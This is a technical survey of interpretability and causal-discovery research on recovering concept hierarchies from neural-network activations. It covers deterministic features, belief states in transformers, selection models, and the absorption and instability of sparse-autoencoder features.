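When a court decides an appeal, its decision causes words such as "APPEALS" and "AFFIRMED" to appear in a document. A network that processes the document may compute from these words a feature that is active on the text of appeal decisions. People may call both the court's decision and the feature "appeal decision". A "concept hierarchy in a language model" could therefore mean a hierarchy of causes of the text or a hierarchy of features that the network computes from it.

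The causes of a text include the facts it reports and the writer's topic, mood and intentions. Identifiability has its usual meaning for these causes, with the text as the observed data. Once the weights are fixed, the activations are functions of the text, so recording them adds no evidence about what caused a particular text.

Unlike the causes of the text, the features the network computes have no hidden values. Anyone with the weights and the input can compute every activation, and the network's code shows how each one depends on earlier ones. The open question is how to describe the activations. For example, the pair (a, a + b) contains the same information as the pair (a, b). A theorem about features can show that only one description meets some criterion, such as sparsity, but researchers still have to justify the criterion.

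### Features without noise of their own

Most of the recovery theorems assume that each variable has its own noise. Suppose f1 and f2 are independent features with variance 1, and the network computes f3 = f1 + f2. The covariance matrix of the three features has rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Its determinant is 0 because f3 has no noise of its own, not because of a latent variable.

A rank-based search would misinterpret this. The covariance block between {f1, f2, f3} and all other features has rank at most 2, whatever the other features are. If the rank is exactly 2 and the search has found no smaller cluster, it adds two latent variables to the graph as parents of the three features.

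Methods that rely on independence tests can also fail when one variable is a function of another. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example X → Y → Z, where Y is a function of X. Given X, Y is fixed, so Y and Z are independent even though Y causes Z. X and Z are also independent given Y. The PC algorithm therefore deletes both of Z's edges and leaves it unconnected. Three successive layers of a transformer form a similar chain, because each layer's full state is a function of the previous layer's.

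Dong and colleagues note that two causal paths rarely cancel exactly, but a sum computed by a network violates faithfulness by construction. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists deterministic relations and exclusive-or relations as sources of violations. If a variable is 1 exactly when two fair coins differ, it is independent of each coin, although the two coins together determine it.

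Geiger, Verma and Pearl extended d-separation to deterministic variables in 1990. Under their rule, called D-separation (capital D), a non-collider or an endpoint also blocks a path if the conditioning set C determines its value. C determines a variable if the variable is in C, or if it is a function of its parents and C determines all of them. Since {f1, f2} determines f3, the rule correctly implies that f3 is independent of its effects given f1 and f2.

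However, f2 and f3 also determine f1, because f1 = f3 − f2. The rule doesn't count f1 as determined, since f3 is a child of f1 rather than a parent, so the rule misses the independences that follow from this equation.

Recovering an unknown graph is harder than predicting independences from a known one. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews methods that remove deterministic variables or add tests to detect them. It points out that these methods recover the graph only up to an equivalence class and do not allow for latent common causes, which a search for a hidden hierarchy is meant to find.

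Another option is to group variables into vectors. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that faithfulness can fail inside a vector, for example among neighbouring points on a climate grid, and still hold between vectors. In a transformer, this would help with f1, f2 and f3 if they were all in the same group. Grouping each whole layer into a vector would not help, because the vectors themselves would then be deterministically related.

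### Next-token prediction and posterior probabilities

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect a network's features to the causes of its text. In their model, discrete latent concepts c cause both the context x and the next token y. The concepts may have any acyclic graph among themselves, and x and y are independent given c. Therefore

p(y | x) = sum over c of p(y | c) · p(c | x).

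Here p(c | x) is the posterior, the probability of each joint state of the concepts given the context. A language model computes p(y | x) in another way. It takes the dot product of its last-layer vector f(x) with a learned vector for each token, then converts the results into probabilities. If training is perfect, the two calculations give the same answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that

f(x) ≈ A · log p(c | x) + b,

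where log p(c | x) lists the logarithms of all the posterior probabilities, and A and b are the same for every context.

The relation is easiest to see when each joint state of the concepts has its own token. Predicting the token is then the same as predicting the state, and the formula is exact. For other cases, the theorem has four conditions:

- Enough tokens have sufficiently different output vectors that the token probabilities determine f(x). Liu and colleagues call this diversity.
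- The context and the next token together almost determine c. The remaining uncertainty, ε, is the total probability of all states except the most likely one.
- Switching between the tokens used in the proof barely changes the distribution of c given the token alone. This change must shrink faster than 1/|log ε| as ε goes to zero.
- Switching between these tokens also barely changes the logarithm of any state's probability given both context and token.

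The logarithmic form is less well supported than the theorem suggests. Let c be binary, and let the next token be "yes" with probability 0.9 if c is 1 and 0.1 if c is 0. Suppose a clearer context raises the posterior probability of c = 1 from 0.99 to 0.999. The log-odds of c = 1 rise from 4.6 to 6.9, but the log-odds of "yes" rise only from 2.11 to 2.19 and can never exceed 2.20. Because f(x) follows the log-odds of the token, f(x) levels off while the log posterior keeps changing.

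The third condition excludes this example because "yes" and "no" imply very different things about c. If the two probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, the condition would be closer to holding, but the token's log-odds would still level off, at 0.20. The error would be smaller mainly because the relation between c and the token would be weaker. The model does imply that f(x) depends on the context only through the posterior.

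Even if the formula held exactly, it would not identify the concepts. Twenty-seven binary concepts have about 134 million joint states, but the last-layer vector of Llama 2 7B has only 4,096 coordinates, so A can't be inverted to recover the posterior. The derivation also applies to any latent model that fits the text and meets the conditions, so if two such hierarchies produced the same distribution of text, f(x) would be related to the posteriors of both by a formula of the same form.

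Because the true concepts are unknown, Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem. They took 27 contrasts between words, such as "accept" and "accepted", "actor" and "actress", or "April" and "avril". For each contrast, they calculated the direction in which the last-layer vector changes and trained a linear classifier to distinguish its two sides. If each classifier responds only to its own contrast, the table of dot products between directions and classifiers is close to an identity matrix. They found this pattern in Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models. In the Pythia and Llama 2 models, it persisted when they used one half of the word pairs for the directions and the other half for the classifiers.

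These results are good evidence that the contrasts have distinct directions but weak evidence for the theorem. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so unrelated classifiers would have small dot products under almost any theory.

Liu and colleagues also tried to estimate ε from the classifiers' outputs. They report the fifth percentile, 0.747, so the estimate was higher in about 95% of cases, but the theorem needs ε to be close to zero. They describe the resulting error term as small because |log 0.747| is 0.29, but it is small because ε is close to 1. At ε = 0.01 it would be 4.6. The estimate is also a poor measure of ε because it requires the probabilities of 27 separate concepts to sum to 1.

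Liu and colleagues also propose using the theorem to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A feature that represents one concept should correlate with a classifier's probability for that concept. For Pythia 2.8B, the average correlation between the classifiers and their best-matching features was 0.70 to 0.77 across four types of SAE. A correlation below 1 could mean that the SAE mixes concepts or that the classifier estimates the posterior poorly. The theorem covers only the last layer, as they acknowledge, but researchers often train SAEs on earlier layers.

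### A cause and a belief about it

Posterior probabilities of causes, often called beliefs, can have a different structure from the causes themselves. Suppose a parcel is late with probability ½ and, independently, damaged with probability ½. The customer complains if either happens, and the text records only whether there was a complaint. Without a complaint, the posterior probabilities of lateness and damage are both 0. With a complaint, both are 2/3, because three of the four equally likely combinations lead to a complaint and each problem occurs in two of those three.

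Although the two causes are uncorrelated, the two beliefs have a correlation of 1, so no method could determine from the beliefs alone that there are two causes.

The difference follows from a general formula. For any two causes a and b and any text x,

Cov(a, b) = Cov(E[a | x], E[b | x]) + average of Cov(a, b | x).

For the parcel, the first term on the right is 1/12 and the second is −1/12. The second term is negative because, once we know there was a complaint, learning that the parcel was late makes damage less likely. The beliefs have the same covariance as the causes only if the second term is zero, which happens when the text fully determines the causes.

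In the running example, L1 and L2 have a correlation of 0.64, and their best linear predictions from the twelve observed variables have a correlation of 0.68. If the arrows into the observed variables had coefficients of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the correlation between the predictions would be 0.85. When the observed variables give weaker evidence about each latent variable, the predictions rely more on what the latent variables have in common.

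The top of the hierarchy changes more fundamentally, because the best prediction of G is exactly 0.274 times the sum of the predictions of L1 to L4. The latent variables themselves have no such exact relation, since G causes L1 to L4 and each of them adds its own noise. The five predictions therefore have a singular covariance matrix, although the five latent variables don't. Even if a network represented the correct beliefs about every level, its features would violate faithfulness and would not have the causal graph of the variables they represent.

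### Belief states in small transformers

Experiments with artificial data show that transformers can represent such beliefs. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated tokens from hidden Markov models, which emit a token each time they move from one hidden state to another. An observer who knows the model can hold a belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state. After each token, the observer multiplies this belief by that token's matrix of transition probabilities and rescales the result to add up to 1.

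One illustration is a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts in the middle and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next, but one who sees "10" can't tell whether the next token is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both observers give 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next. For the token after that, the first observer is certain of 0, while the second gives 0 only a ¼ chance. A network that didn't distinguish these two situations would make worse predictions later.

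In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. They then used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream. The correct beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the regression recovered that pattern closely, even on the 80% of cases left out of the regression. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

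A second process, RRXOR, emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. In this process, many different beliefs imply the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). This is strong evidence that the network represented more than its next prediction. But the regression succeeded only with the activations of all layers combined, so a search through one layer could miss such a belief.

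The Mess3 result is a fit to the probabilities themselves, whereas Liu and colleagues' formula uses their logarithms. Both can be good approximations when probabilities are moderate. Between probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, log-odds run from −0.85 to 0.85, and a straight line with the same slope at 0.5 runs from −0.8 to 0.8. The two descriptions differ sharply near 0 and 1. Good prediction does not require a linear representation, since Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without one.

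These experiments do not solve the identifiability problem for causes, because the researchers already knew the hidden process and used it to calculate the regression targets. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent beliefs about the states of the smallest one, which need not be the mechanism that produced the data. Their processes had only three to five states. They expect natural language to require more states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a network could represent the beliefs only in compressed form.

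### What interventions add

A regression can find information that the network never uses. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether their transformers use the belief states to update predictions. An intervention could test this by moving the activations from one belief state towards another and checking whether the predicted tokens change to match.

In an interchange intervention, a common way to test what a network computes, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the activations from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. In causal abstraction, a simpler causal model describes the network if it correctly predicts the effects of these swaps. Such tests concern only what the network computes. If the input is a customer's complaint, changing a feature for "the parcel was late" may change the network's reply, but the change is not evidence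 about why the customer complained.

Interventions also don't determine which description to choose. Suppose a network has activations a and b and outputs a + b. It can be described with the variables a and b, or with a and s, where s = a + b. In the first run, a = 1 and b = 2, so the output is 3. In the second run, a = 5.

- If we copy a and keep b, the output becomes 7, as the first description predicts.
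- If we copy a and keep s, b has to become −2 and the output stays at 3, as the second description predicts.

Both descriptions pass every such test, but a affects the output in only one of them. Whether a has an effect depends on what the researcher holds fixed. We could reject the second description if activations like (5, −2) never occurred on real inputs, but not if a and b varied independently over a wide range.

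In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues remove this freedom by assuming sparsity. They sort a model's responses into classes of behaviour and look for the concepts that explain the classes. In their example, a language model is given a short biography and asked whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Its output is yes for high-income occupations and no for low-income ones, but depends on gender for medium-income ones.

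The theorem has two assumptions. The log-odds between classes must be linear in the concepts, and for each concept, there must be two classes that differ only in that concept. Gender meets the second assumption because the two medium-income classes differ only in gender. Under these assumptions, the method recovers each concept from the activations up to order and scale. Under the first assumption alone, it would recover only an arbitrary invertible linear mixture of the concepts, plus a constant.

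In simulations with two or three concepts, the recovered concepts had average correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for methods without the sparsity constraint. However, the researchers designed the data to satisfy the assumption, which they say can't be verified in their case study of why language models refuse requests.

The definition of these concepts uses interchange interventions in the assumed high-level model. Training uses only the activations and the behaviour labels, so the network itself still has to be tested. Every concept also affects the behaviour directly, and the theorem doesn't recover any arrows between concepts, so it can't show that one concept is above another.

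## Abstract concepts as effects of their parts, tested on trained generative models

In the hierarchies so far, the abstract variable comes first, so G causes L1 and L1 causes X1. Kong and colleagues reverse the arrows in *Beyond the Black Box*. In their selection model, parts determine a whole, as wheels, a frame and handlebars make a bicycle when arranged correctly. Each whole is a selection variable, and the data contain only the combinations of parts that give it one of its allowed values. For example, the data contain no pictures of wheels floating beside a frame, because nobody takes them.

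Suppose a frame and a pair of wheels can each be in any of ten positions, and they form a bicycle only if the positions match. In pictures of bicycles, the frame's position then determines the wheels' position. In a top-down model where "bicycle" causes both parts and nothing else connects them, the two positions are independent given "bicycle", so they match in only one picture in ten. Kong and colleagues argue that a top-down model therefore needs extra arrows between the parts. With ten parts, it could need 45 of them. They conclude that the selection model is more minimal, because it needs only the ten arrows from the parts to the whole.

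This argument leaves out a simpler top-down model, in which the bicycle's position is a second latent cause of every part. That model has ten extra arrows instead of 45, so the number of arrows is not enough to determine whether the concept causes its parts or the reverse.

If the arrows do point upwards, the earlier theorems no longer apply. If X1 and X2 caused L1 in the running example, L1 would be a collider, and conditioning on L1 would make X1 and X2 dependent rather than independent. There would be no latent common cause to find, but some of the methods that look for one would return one anyway.

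### Selection that looks like a common cause

*Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Dai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an "inverse tetrad". Let X1 to X4 be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, let Y = X1 − 2·X2 + 3·X3 − 4·X4, and suppose the dataset keeps only cases with one value of Y. In those cases, the covariance of any two of the X variables is minus the product of their weights, divided by 30 (the variance of Y). The three tetrad products are therefore equal, at 0.027, as they would be if one latent variable had caused all four. Keeping a range of values, such as Y between 3 and 10, shrinks every covariance by the same factor, so the tetrad products are still equal.

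Here, the signs of the covariances can distinguish selection from a single common cause. With one common cause, the product σ12σ13σ23 can't be negative, because it contains each coefficient twice. After this selection, it is −0.0013. But if the dataset kept only extreme values of Y, all the covariances would change sign, so the product would be positive and would no longer rule out a common cause.

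Dai and colleagues extend the trek separation theorem to such data. They add each selection variable to the graph, and to both the rows and the columns of the covariance block. The rank after selection is the size of the smallest blocking pair in this larger problem, minus the number of selection variables. In the inverse tetrad, Y must block on both sides, so the rank is 2 − 1 = 1. The theorem assumes that the variables follow a linear Gaussian model before selection, and that each selection variable is a weighted sum of them plus independent noise of any distribution.

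Some patterns of independence distinguish selection from latent causes. Suppose X1 and X4 are independent given X2 and X3, X2 and X3 are independent given X1 and X4, and no other independences hold. Then selection must involve all four variables. Ranks can distinguish selection from latent causes in more cases, but nobody has yet characterised which graphs with selection have the same ranks.

Dai and colleagues use this theorem to build a method for questionnaires. It assumes that each latent variable has at least two pure children and that selection acts on the latent variables, for instance because people with certain traits are more willing to answer. The method uses ranks to find which latent variables are independent given others in the selected data. It then turns these independences into a graph with the FCI algorithm, which is related to PC but allows for hidden causes and selection.

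In simulations with 5 to 20 latent variables, the method was more accurate than three others, but the researchers gave it the correct clusters, while the others each received one observed variable per latent variable. On a personality questionnaire that Dong and colleagues had analysed without considering selection, the method found signs of selection on agreeableness. Agreeable people may be more likely to fill in questionnaires, but there is no independent evidence to check this.

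### Recovering continuous concepts

Kong and colleagues prove one theorem for images and another for text. In the image model, a caption is at the top, several levels of continuous visual concepts are below it, and the image is at the bottom. The theorem recovers every concept component-wise under five conditions:

- At each level, the concepts and some independent noise together determine the image, and the image determines them, through differentiable functions.
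- The distribution of the parts given the wholes has a smooth density.
- The wholes affect their parts with sufficient variability. For a whole with n parts, this means that at any values of the parts there are n + 1 values of the whole that change the slope of the log-density in n independent directions.
- Each part belongs to some set of wholes that have no other part in common.
- The fitted model gives each whole no more parts than it really has.

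The fitted model must also meet the first two conditions and reproduce the data.

A linear Gaussian hierarchy can never satisfy sufficient variability when a whole has several parts. For example, suppose a whole Z has two parts that are uncorrelated given Z, each Gaussian with mean Z and variance 1. Moving Z from 0 to 1 shifts the two slopes by (1, 1), and moving it from 0 to 2 shifts them by (2, 2). The condition fails because both shifts have the same direction. If the second part has mean Z² instead, the shifts are (1, 1) and (2, 4), and the condition holds.

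Taken literally, the condition also contradicts the selection model. If the parts determine the whole, the whole can have only one value for any given parts, but the condition requires at least two. The theorem can therefore apply only when the parts determine the whole approximately.

The proof works from the top down:

1. Changing one element of the caption changes the distribution of only the concepts connected to it. The true and fitted models must agree on how the log-density changes. In the fitted model, this change does not depend on the unconnected concepts, so varying one of those cannot alter the true block of connected concepts. Sufficient variability ensures that no effects cancel.
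2. The sizes of the blocks reveal their overlaps. If {A, B} and {A, C} have two members each and three in total, they share one concept, and the overlap recovers it by itself.
3. The recovered concepts then replace the caption, and the same steps recover the level below.

Without the limit on parts, the first step shows only that the fitted block is at least as large as the true one. That step also assumes that the concepts outside the block are independent of those inside, which is false when A and C share another whole. Comparing captions that differ in only one element would probably fix this, but the variability condition would also need to change.

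Every step of the proof uses only the distribution of the parts given the wholes. A top-down model also has such a distribution, so the theorem can't show that the arrows point from parts to wholes.

### Recovering discrete concepts

In the text model, the observed variables are words and every concept has a limited number of states. This theorem also has five conditions. "Natural selection" means some states of each whole never occur, although random combinations of its parts would produce them. "Bottlenecks" means each whole has fewer states than its parts have jointly. The other three are the minimality conditions discussed earlier: different states of a whole imply different distributions for the rest of the text (minimal supports), no two latent variables have the same neighbours (no twins), and no latent variable can be split further (maximality).

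The proof works from the bottom up. Suppose two positions in a text each hold one of three words, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Let the whole be the remainder when the sum of the two numbers is divided by 3, and suppose only remainders 0 and 1 occur. The text then contains six of the nine possible pairs.

The first step of the proof is to find which words belong to the same whole. For each word, this means finding the smallest set of other words that, once known, reduces the number of states needed to explain the word's relation to the rest of the text. In the example, the first word needs three states, but knowing the second word leaves only two possible values for the first, so two states are enough.

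The proof then merges combinations that have the same implications for the rest of the text. The pairs (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1) all have remainder 0, so they become one state of the whole. The pairs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2) become the other state. To find the next level, the proof treats the recovered whole as an observed variable.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar model to the step-by-step solutions that language models write. Someone adding 58 and 67, for example, must write 5 and carry 1 because 8 + 7 = 15, so most combinations of digit and carry never occur. Under the paper's theorem, the hierarchy can be recovered from the full distribution of valid solutions to each problem.

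Training demonstrations may cover only part of that distribution. If they omit solutions that make up half the probability, the data cannot distinguish the true distribution from one in which those solutions never occur. Kong, Liu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can fill this gap, because the model tries solutions outside the demonstrations and receives a reward when they work. In their experiments on transforming strings, models trained this way could combine familiar operations into new sequences. This is evidence of useful generalisation, but the models could generalise without recovering the true hierarchy.

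### Concept graphs from an image generator

Kong and colleagues looked for such hierarchies in a trained network, Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose timesteps count down from heavy noise to a finished image. They treated timestep 899 as the abstract level, 500 as the middle level and 100 as the concrete level, and trained a separate sparse autoencoder at each. Each autoencoder had 5,120 features, ten of which could be active at a time. For every image, they recorded whether each feature was among the most active, then ran the PC algorithm on these yes-or-no values to find links between the levels.

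In one of the resulting graphs, a feature at timestep 899 covers a cat's whole face, a feature at 500 covers the centre of the face, and two features at 100 cover the eyes and the mouth. Strengthening the whole-face feature changed the face and the fur pattern, while strengthening an eye feature changed only the shape and colour of the eyes.

They also measured how much of the image the strongest feature affected and how much the image changed when they switched that feature off. The second measurement used 10,000 captions and LPIPS, a measure of visible difference that is 0 for identical images.

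| Timestep | Share of image area affected by the strongest feature | Change when it is switched off (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 899 | 0.53 | 0.220 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.002 |

The first measurement distinguishes timestep 899 from the other two timesteps, but those two barely differ. The second shows much larger differences, but by timestep 100 the image is nearly finished, so no small change to the activations can alter it much. A comparison with the effects of random changes of the same size at each timestep would show how much of the difference comes from the features. A feature that affects a large area also need not be abstract, since it could represent the background colour.

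The steering results can't establish the direction of the causal arrows either. Stable Diffusion computes timestep 899 before timestep 100, so early features can affect later ones but not the reverse. If a whole were only an effect of its parts, changing it would leave the parts as they were. Kong and colleagues explain that generation runs the selection process backwards, first choosing the whole and then drawing parts that fit it. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but a top-down hierarchy would produce the same results.

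The sampler in these experiments adds fresh noise between timesteps, so the features at timestep 100 are not a fixed function of those at timestep 899. This is an advantage over using a transformer's layers.

The features are also useful for controlling generated images. Suppressing a nudity feature reduced the rate at which a detector found nudity from 17.8% to 0.25% on one benchmark, while images generated from ordinary captions matched the captions as well as before. The method had the lowest rate on two of the four benchmarks, although the paper claims the best results on all four. Suppressing a feature only requires finding it, so these results don't depend on the arrows being correct.

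Image editing comes closer to testing the hierarchy, because Kong and colleagues compared their method with an SAE that ignored the levels. When they added a tabby pattern to a cat's face, the edited image's similarity to the original was 0.93 with the hierarchy and 0.83 without it. When they replaced a rock with a tree stump, the scores were 0.96 and 0.95. Choosing a suitable timestep therefore seems to help with at least some edits, but it could help even if the links between individual features were wrong.

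### Few active features and few links

The theorem for images requires a limit on how many parts each whole has in the graph, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) limits how many features are active on each input. Kong and colleagues say that limiting active features approximates limiting parts, but a model can easily satisfy one limit and violate the other.

Limiting the number of active features does not limit the number of links between a concept and its parts. If the concept "animal" has 1,000 possible parts, such as fins, hooves and feathers, and each picture shows three of them, ten active features are enough for every picture, but "animal" still has 1,000 links. A graph with few links per whole can also require many active features. If every picture contains 100 wholes with two parts each, ten active features cannot represent any of the pictures. Kong and colleagues also train the SAE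 for each timestep separately, so the training objective contains no penalty on links between levels.

The two limits are related if a whole is present only when all its parts are. If each input has ten active features, such a whole can't have more than ten parts. But it might have only three, in which case this limit would be too loose. Many concepts also don't need all their parts to be present. For example, a picture can show a bicycle with its handlebars hidden.

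Kong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly check assumptions about hidden causes and that theirs may not always hold. They defend their assumptions by arguing that concepts usually have few causes and that language is structured and compressible. They also cite their experiments as support, because limiting the active features produced graphs that people could interpret.

To test this, they varied the number of active features at timestep 500 and generated 100 images of pandas. They then measured how much the areas covered by different features overlapped and how much of the image the features covered in total.

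| Active features | Overlap | Share of image covered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.108 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.089 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.235 | 37% |

Ten features gave the least overlap and the best coverage, although coverage varied considerably between images, with standard deviations of 12 to 17 percentage points. This is a good reason to choose ten for a readable graph, but it is weak evidence that the graph is correct, because a graph with fewer links is easier to read whether or not those links are right.

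Another difficulty is that the theorem compares two complete models of the data and doesn't identify which directions in a particular network's activations are the concepts of such a model. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, but its training doesn't require that its features, together with some independent noise, determine the image. Even if the theorem holds, a network could generate perfect images while its SAE features mix several true concepts.

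PC is also a poor match for the selection model, because it assumes that the data contain no selection. If two parts are independent in the world, but the data contain only some values of the whole they produce, then the parts are dependent in the data whether or not the whole is held fixed. PC would therefore link the parts directly and fail to identify the whole as their common effect. FCI would match the selection model better.

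### Concept graphs from a language model

For text, Kong and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and existing SAEs from Gemma Scope. They divided each document into three consecutive segments and took features from layer 18 for the first, layer 19 for the second and layer 20 for the third. They treated the first segment's features as the most concrete and the third's as the most abstract, and again used PC to link features across the segments.

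The top feature in one example graph is labelled "yell mode" and responds to capitalised words with a strong tone. A feature for emphasis or intensity is below it, and three features related to importance are at the bottom. The labels form a plausible hierarchy, but there is no known graph to compare it with.

The design also makes it hard to tell why the features are linked. A document with an angry tone throughout may activate related features in all three segments, even if none of those features is more abstract than the others. Because the layer changes with the position, any difference between the levels could come from either. Using the same layer for all three segments, or reversing the order of the layers, would help separate the effects of layer and position.

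The levels also differ from those in the text theorem, where a whole is a function of the words that make it up. The last third of a document is not a function of the first two thirds, and its layer-20 features also respond to words that the earlier segments don't contain.

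## Whether concept features in activations meet the conditions

The concept graphs for Stable Diffusion and Gemma use SAE features as the variables of a causal model. Whether a recovery theorem applies to these variables depends on both how well the SAE works and the concepts themselves. Some concepts would violate the theorem's conditions even if an SAE feature represented each one perfectly.

### Dogs, cats and animals

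Suppose 10% of documents are about a dog, another 10% are about a cat, and no documents are about both or about any other animal. A perfect SAE has one feature for each of the concepts "animal", "dog" and "cat", equal to 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. Among the animal documents, the "dog" and "cat" features each equal 1 half the time but never together, so their covariance is 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, the lowest possible value for two yes-or-no variables. "Dog" and "cat" therefore can't be pure children of "animal" with no arrow between them, because such children would be independent given "animal".

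An arrow between "dog" and "cat" would explain this dependence, but it would create a triangle, which many of the theorems forbid. "Animal" also has no noise of its own, because it always equals the sum of "dog" and "cat". A better model replaces all three features with one categorical variable whose states are "dog", "cat" and "neither". Words such as "bark" and "purr" could be its pure children. But this model no longer has "animal" above "dog", since "animal" just means that the state is "dog" or "cat".

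Exclusive features can also pass tetrad tests even if they share no latent variable. If two features are active with probabilities p1 and p2 but never together, their covariance is −p1·p2. For four such features, each of the three tetrad products equals p1·p2·p3·p4, so all the equalities hold whatever the features mean. Features that each respond to a single word are exclusive in this way, because a token can't be both "dog" and "Tuesday". A search that used only such features and only tetrads would put them all under one latent variable. Checking the signs of the covariances would reveal the mistake, as with the inverse tetrad.

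### When the parent's feature stays silent

Real SAEs add a further problem because training for sparsity can make a general feature inactive exactly where a more specific one is active, as *A is for Absorption* showed (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024).

Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about a dog produces the sum of the two. An SAE can reconstruct this sum exactly with both features at activation 1, for a total of 2, or with a single feature that points halfway between them, at activation 1.41. The second reconstruction has fewer active features and a lower total activation, so the usual sparsity penalties are lower for it, but it requires the "animal" feature to be inactive on texts about dogs.

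| Pair of features | Covariance without absorption | Covariance when "dog" absorbs "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and dog | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Animal and cat | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Dog and cat | −0.01 | −0.01 |

A method that infers the hierarchy from these covariances would place "cat" under "animal" and leave "dog" out. In this small example, the "animal" feature has become a copy of "cat" because there are no other animals.

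Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four known features, the first active 25% of the time and the others 5% each. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they were independent. When the second could be active only together with the first, the SAE's feature for the first was inactive whenever the second was active. The covariance of the two true features is 0.0375, but the covariance of the corresponding SAE features is −0.01.

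They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One Gemma Scope feature responds to tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but does not activate on "short". Another feature responds to variants of "short" and contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off this second feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from it, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the component had caused the reduction.

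Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They consider their measure conservative because it counts a case only when the general feature doesn't activate at all and one specific feature clearly activates in its place. All of this evidence concerns first letters, which are a matter of spelling, so absorption rates for concepts such as "animal" could be quite different.

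Absorption mostly harms methods that look for the parent among the SAE's own features. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods rely on coverage, the rule that a child should be active only when its parent is. After absorption, "dog" is never active with "animal", so the correct pair fails this test. Incorrect pairs can pass it, because a feature that is active on every token covers all the others. *Tree SAE* adds a condition on how parent and child reconstruct the activation, and reports that its SAE learns hierarchical pairs much better than existing SAEs.

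An SAE can also lose the children and keep the parent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, although it is nearly the opposite failure. In their model, k related concepts are active at once and α is the size of the detail specific to each. Each active feature adds λ to the loss, so separate features add kλ. One shared feature adds λ, plus α² for each concept's lost detail. They derive that the shared feature gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which is 0.375 for three concepts and α = 0.5. The formula predicted the λ at which the SAE switched to a shared feature to within 15% in all 30 of their synthetic settings. A heavier sparsity penalty can therefore remove children that a recovery theorem needs.

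### Features with several parents

The variables available to connect also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. A small SAE might learn three features for colours and three for shapes. A larger one might learn nine features, one for each colour-shape pair such as "blue square", because one active feature per picture is sparser than two.

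The covariances of the larger set contain much less information about the structure. Suppose colours and shapes are independent and equally likely. In the small SAE, "blue" and "red" have covariance −0.11 while "blue" and "square" have covariance 0, so the features form two groups. In the larger SAE, every pair has covariance −0.012. "Blue square" has the same covariance with "blue circle" as with "red circle", so the covariances give no information about the separate colours and shapes.

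The features' directions may still contain the hierarchy. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with only 2,304 dictionary entries, on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It broke down a feature for Einstein into entries for science, famous people, Germany and a few others. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's entries, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the entries accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

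If these entries are parents of the Einstein feature, it isn't a pure child of any of them. This alone doesn't rule out applying the theorems, since several of them allow some impure variables as long as each latent variable has enough pure children elsewhere. But it means a larger dictionary won't necessarily supply more pure children.

Mixing simple and combined features in one dictionary causes another ambiguity. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) applies a classical result about sparse codes to SAEs. Codes with at most m active features are unique if the directions of every 2m features are linearly independent. This condition fails for m = 2 if the direction of "blue square" is the sum of the directions of "blue" and "square". The same activation vector can then be coded exactly as either "blue square" alone or "blue" plus "square".

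### Agreement between training runs

An easy way to test whether SAE features are well defined is to retrain the SAE from different random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for several language models. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors had the same best match in the second SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs for Pythia 160M with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of their features, and two for Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features each shared 30%.

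They doubt that absorption is the main reason. Absorption increases with sparsity and longer training, whereas agreement between their SAEs also increased with both.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found more agreement between runs. The average feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

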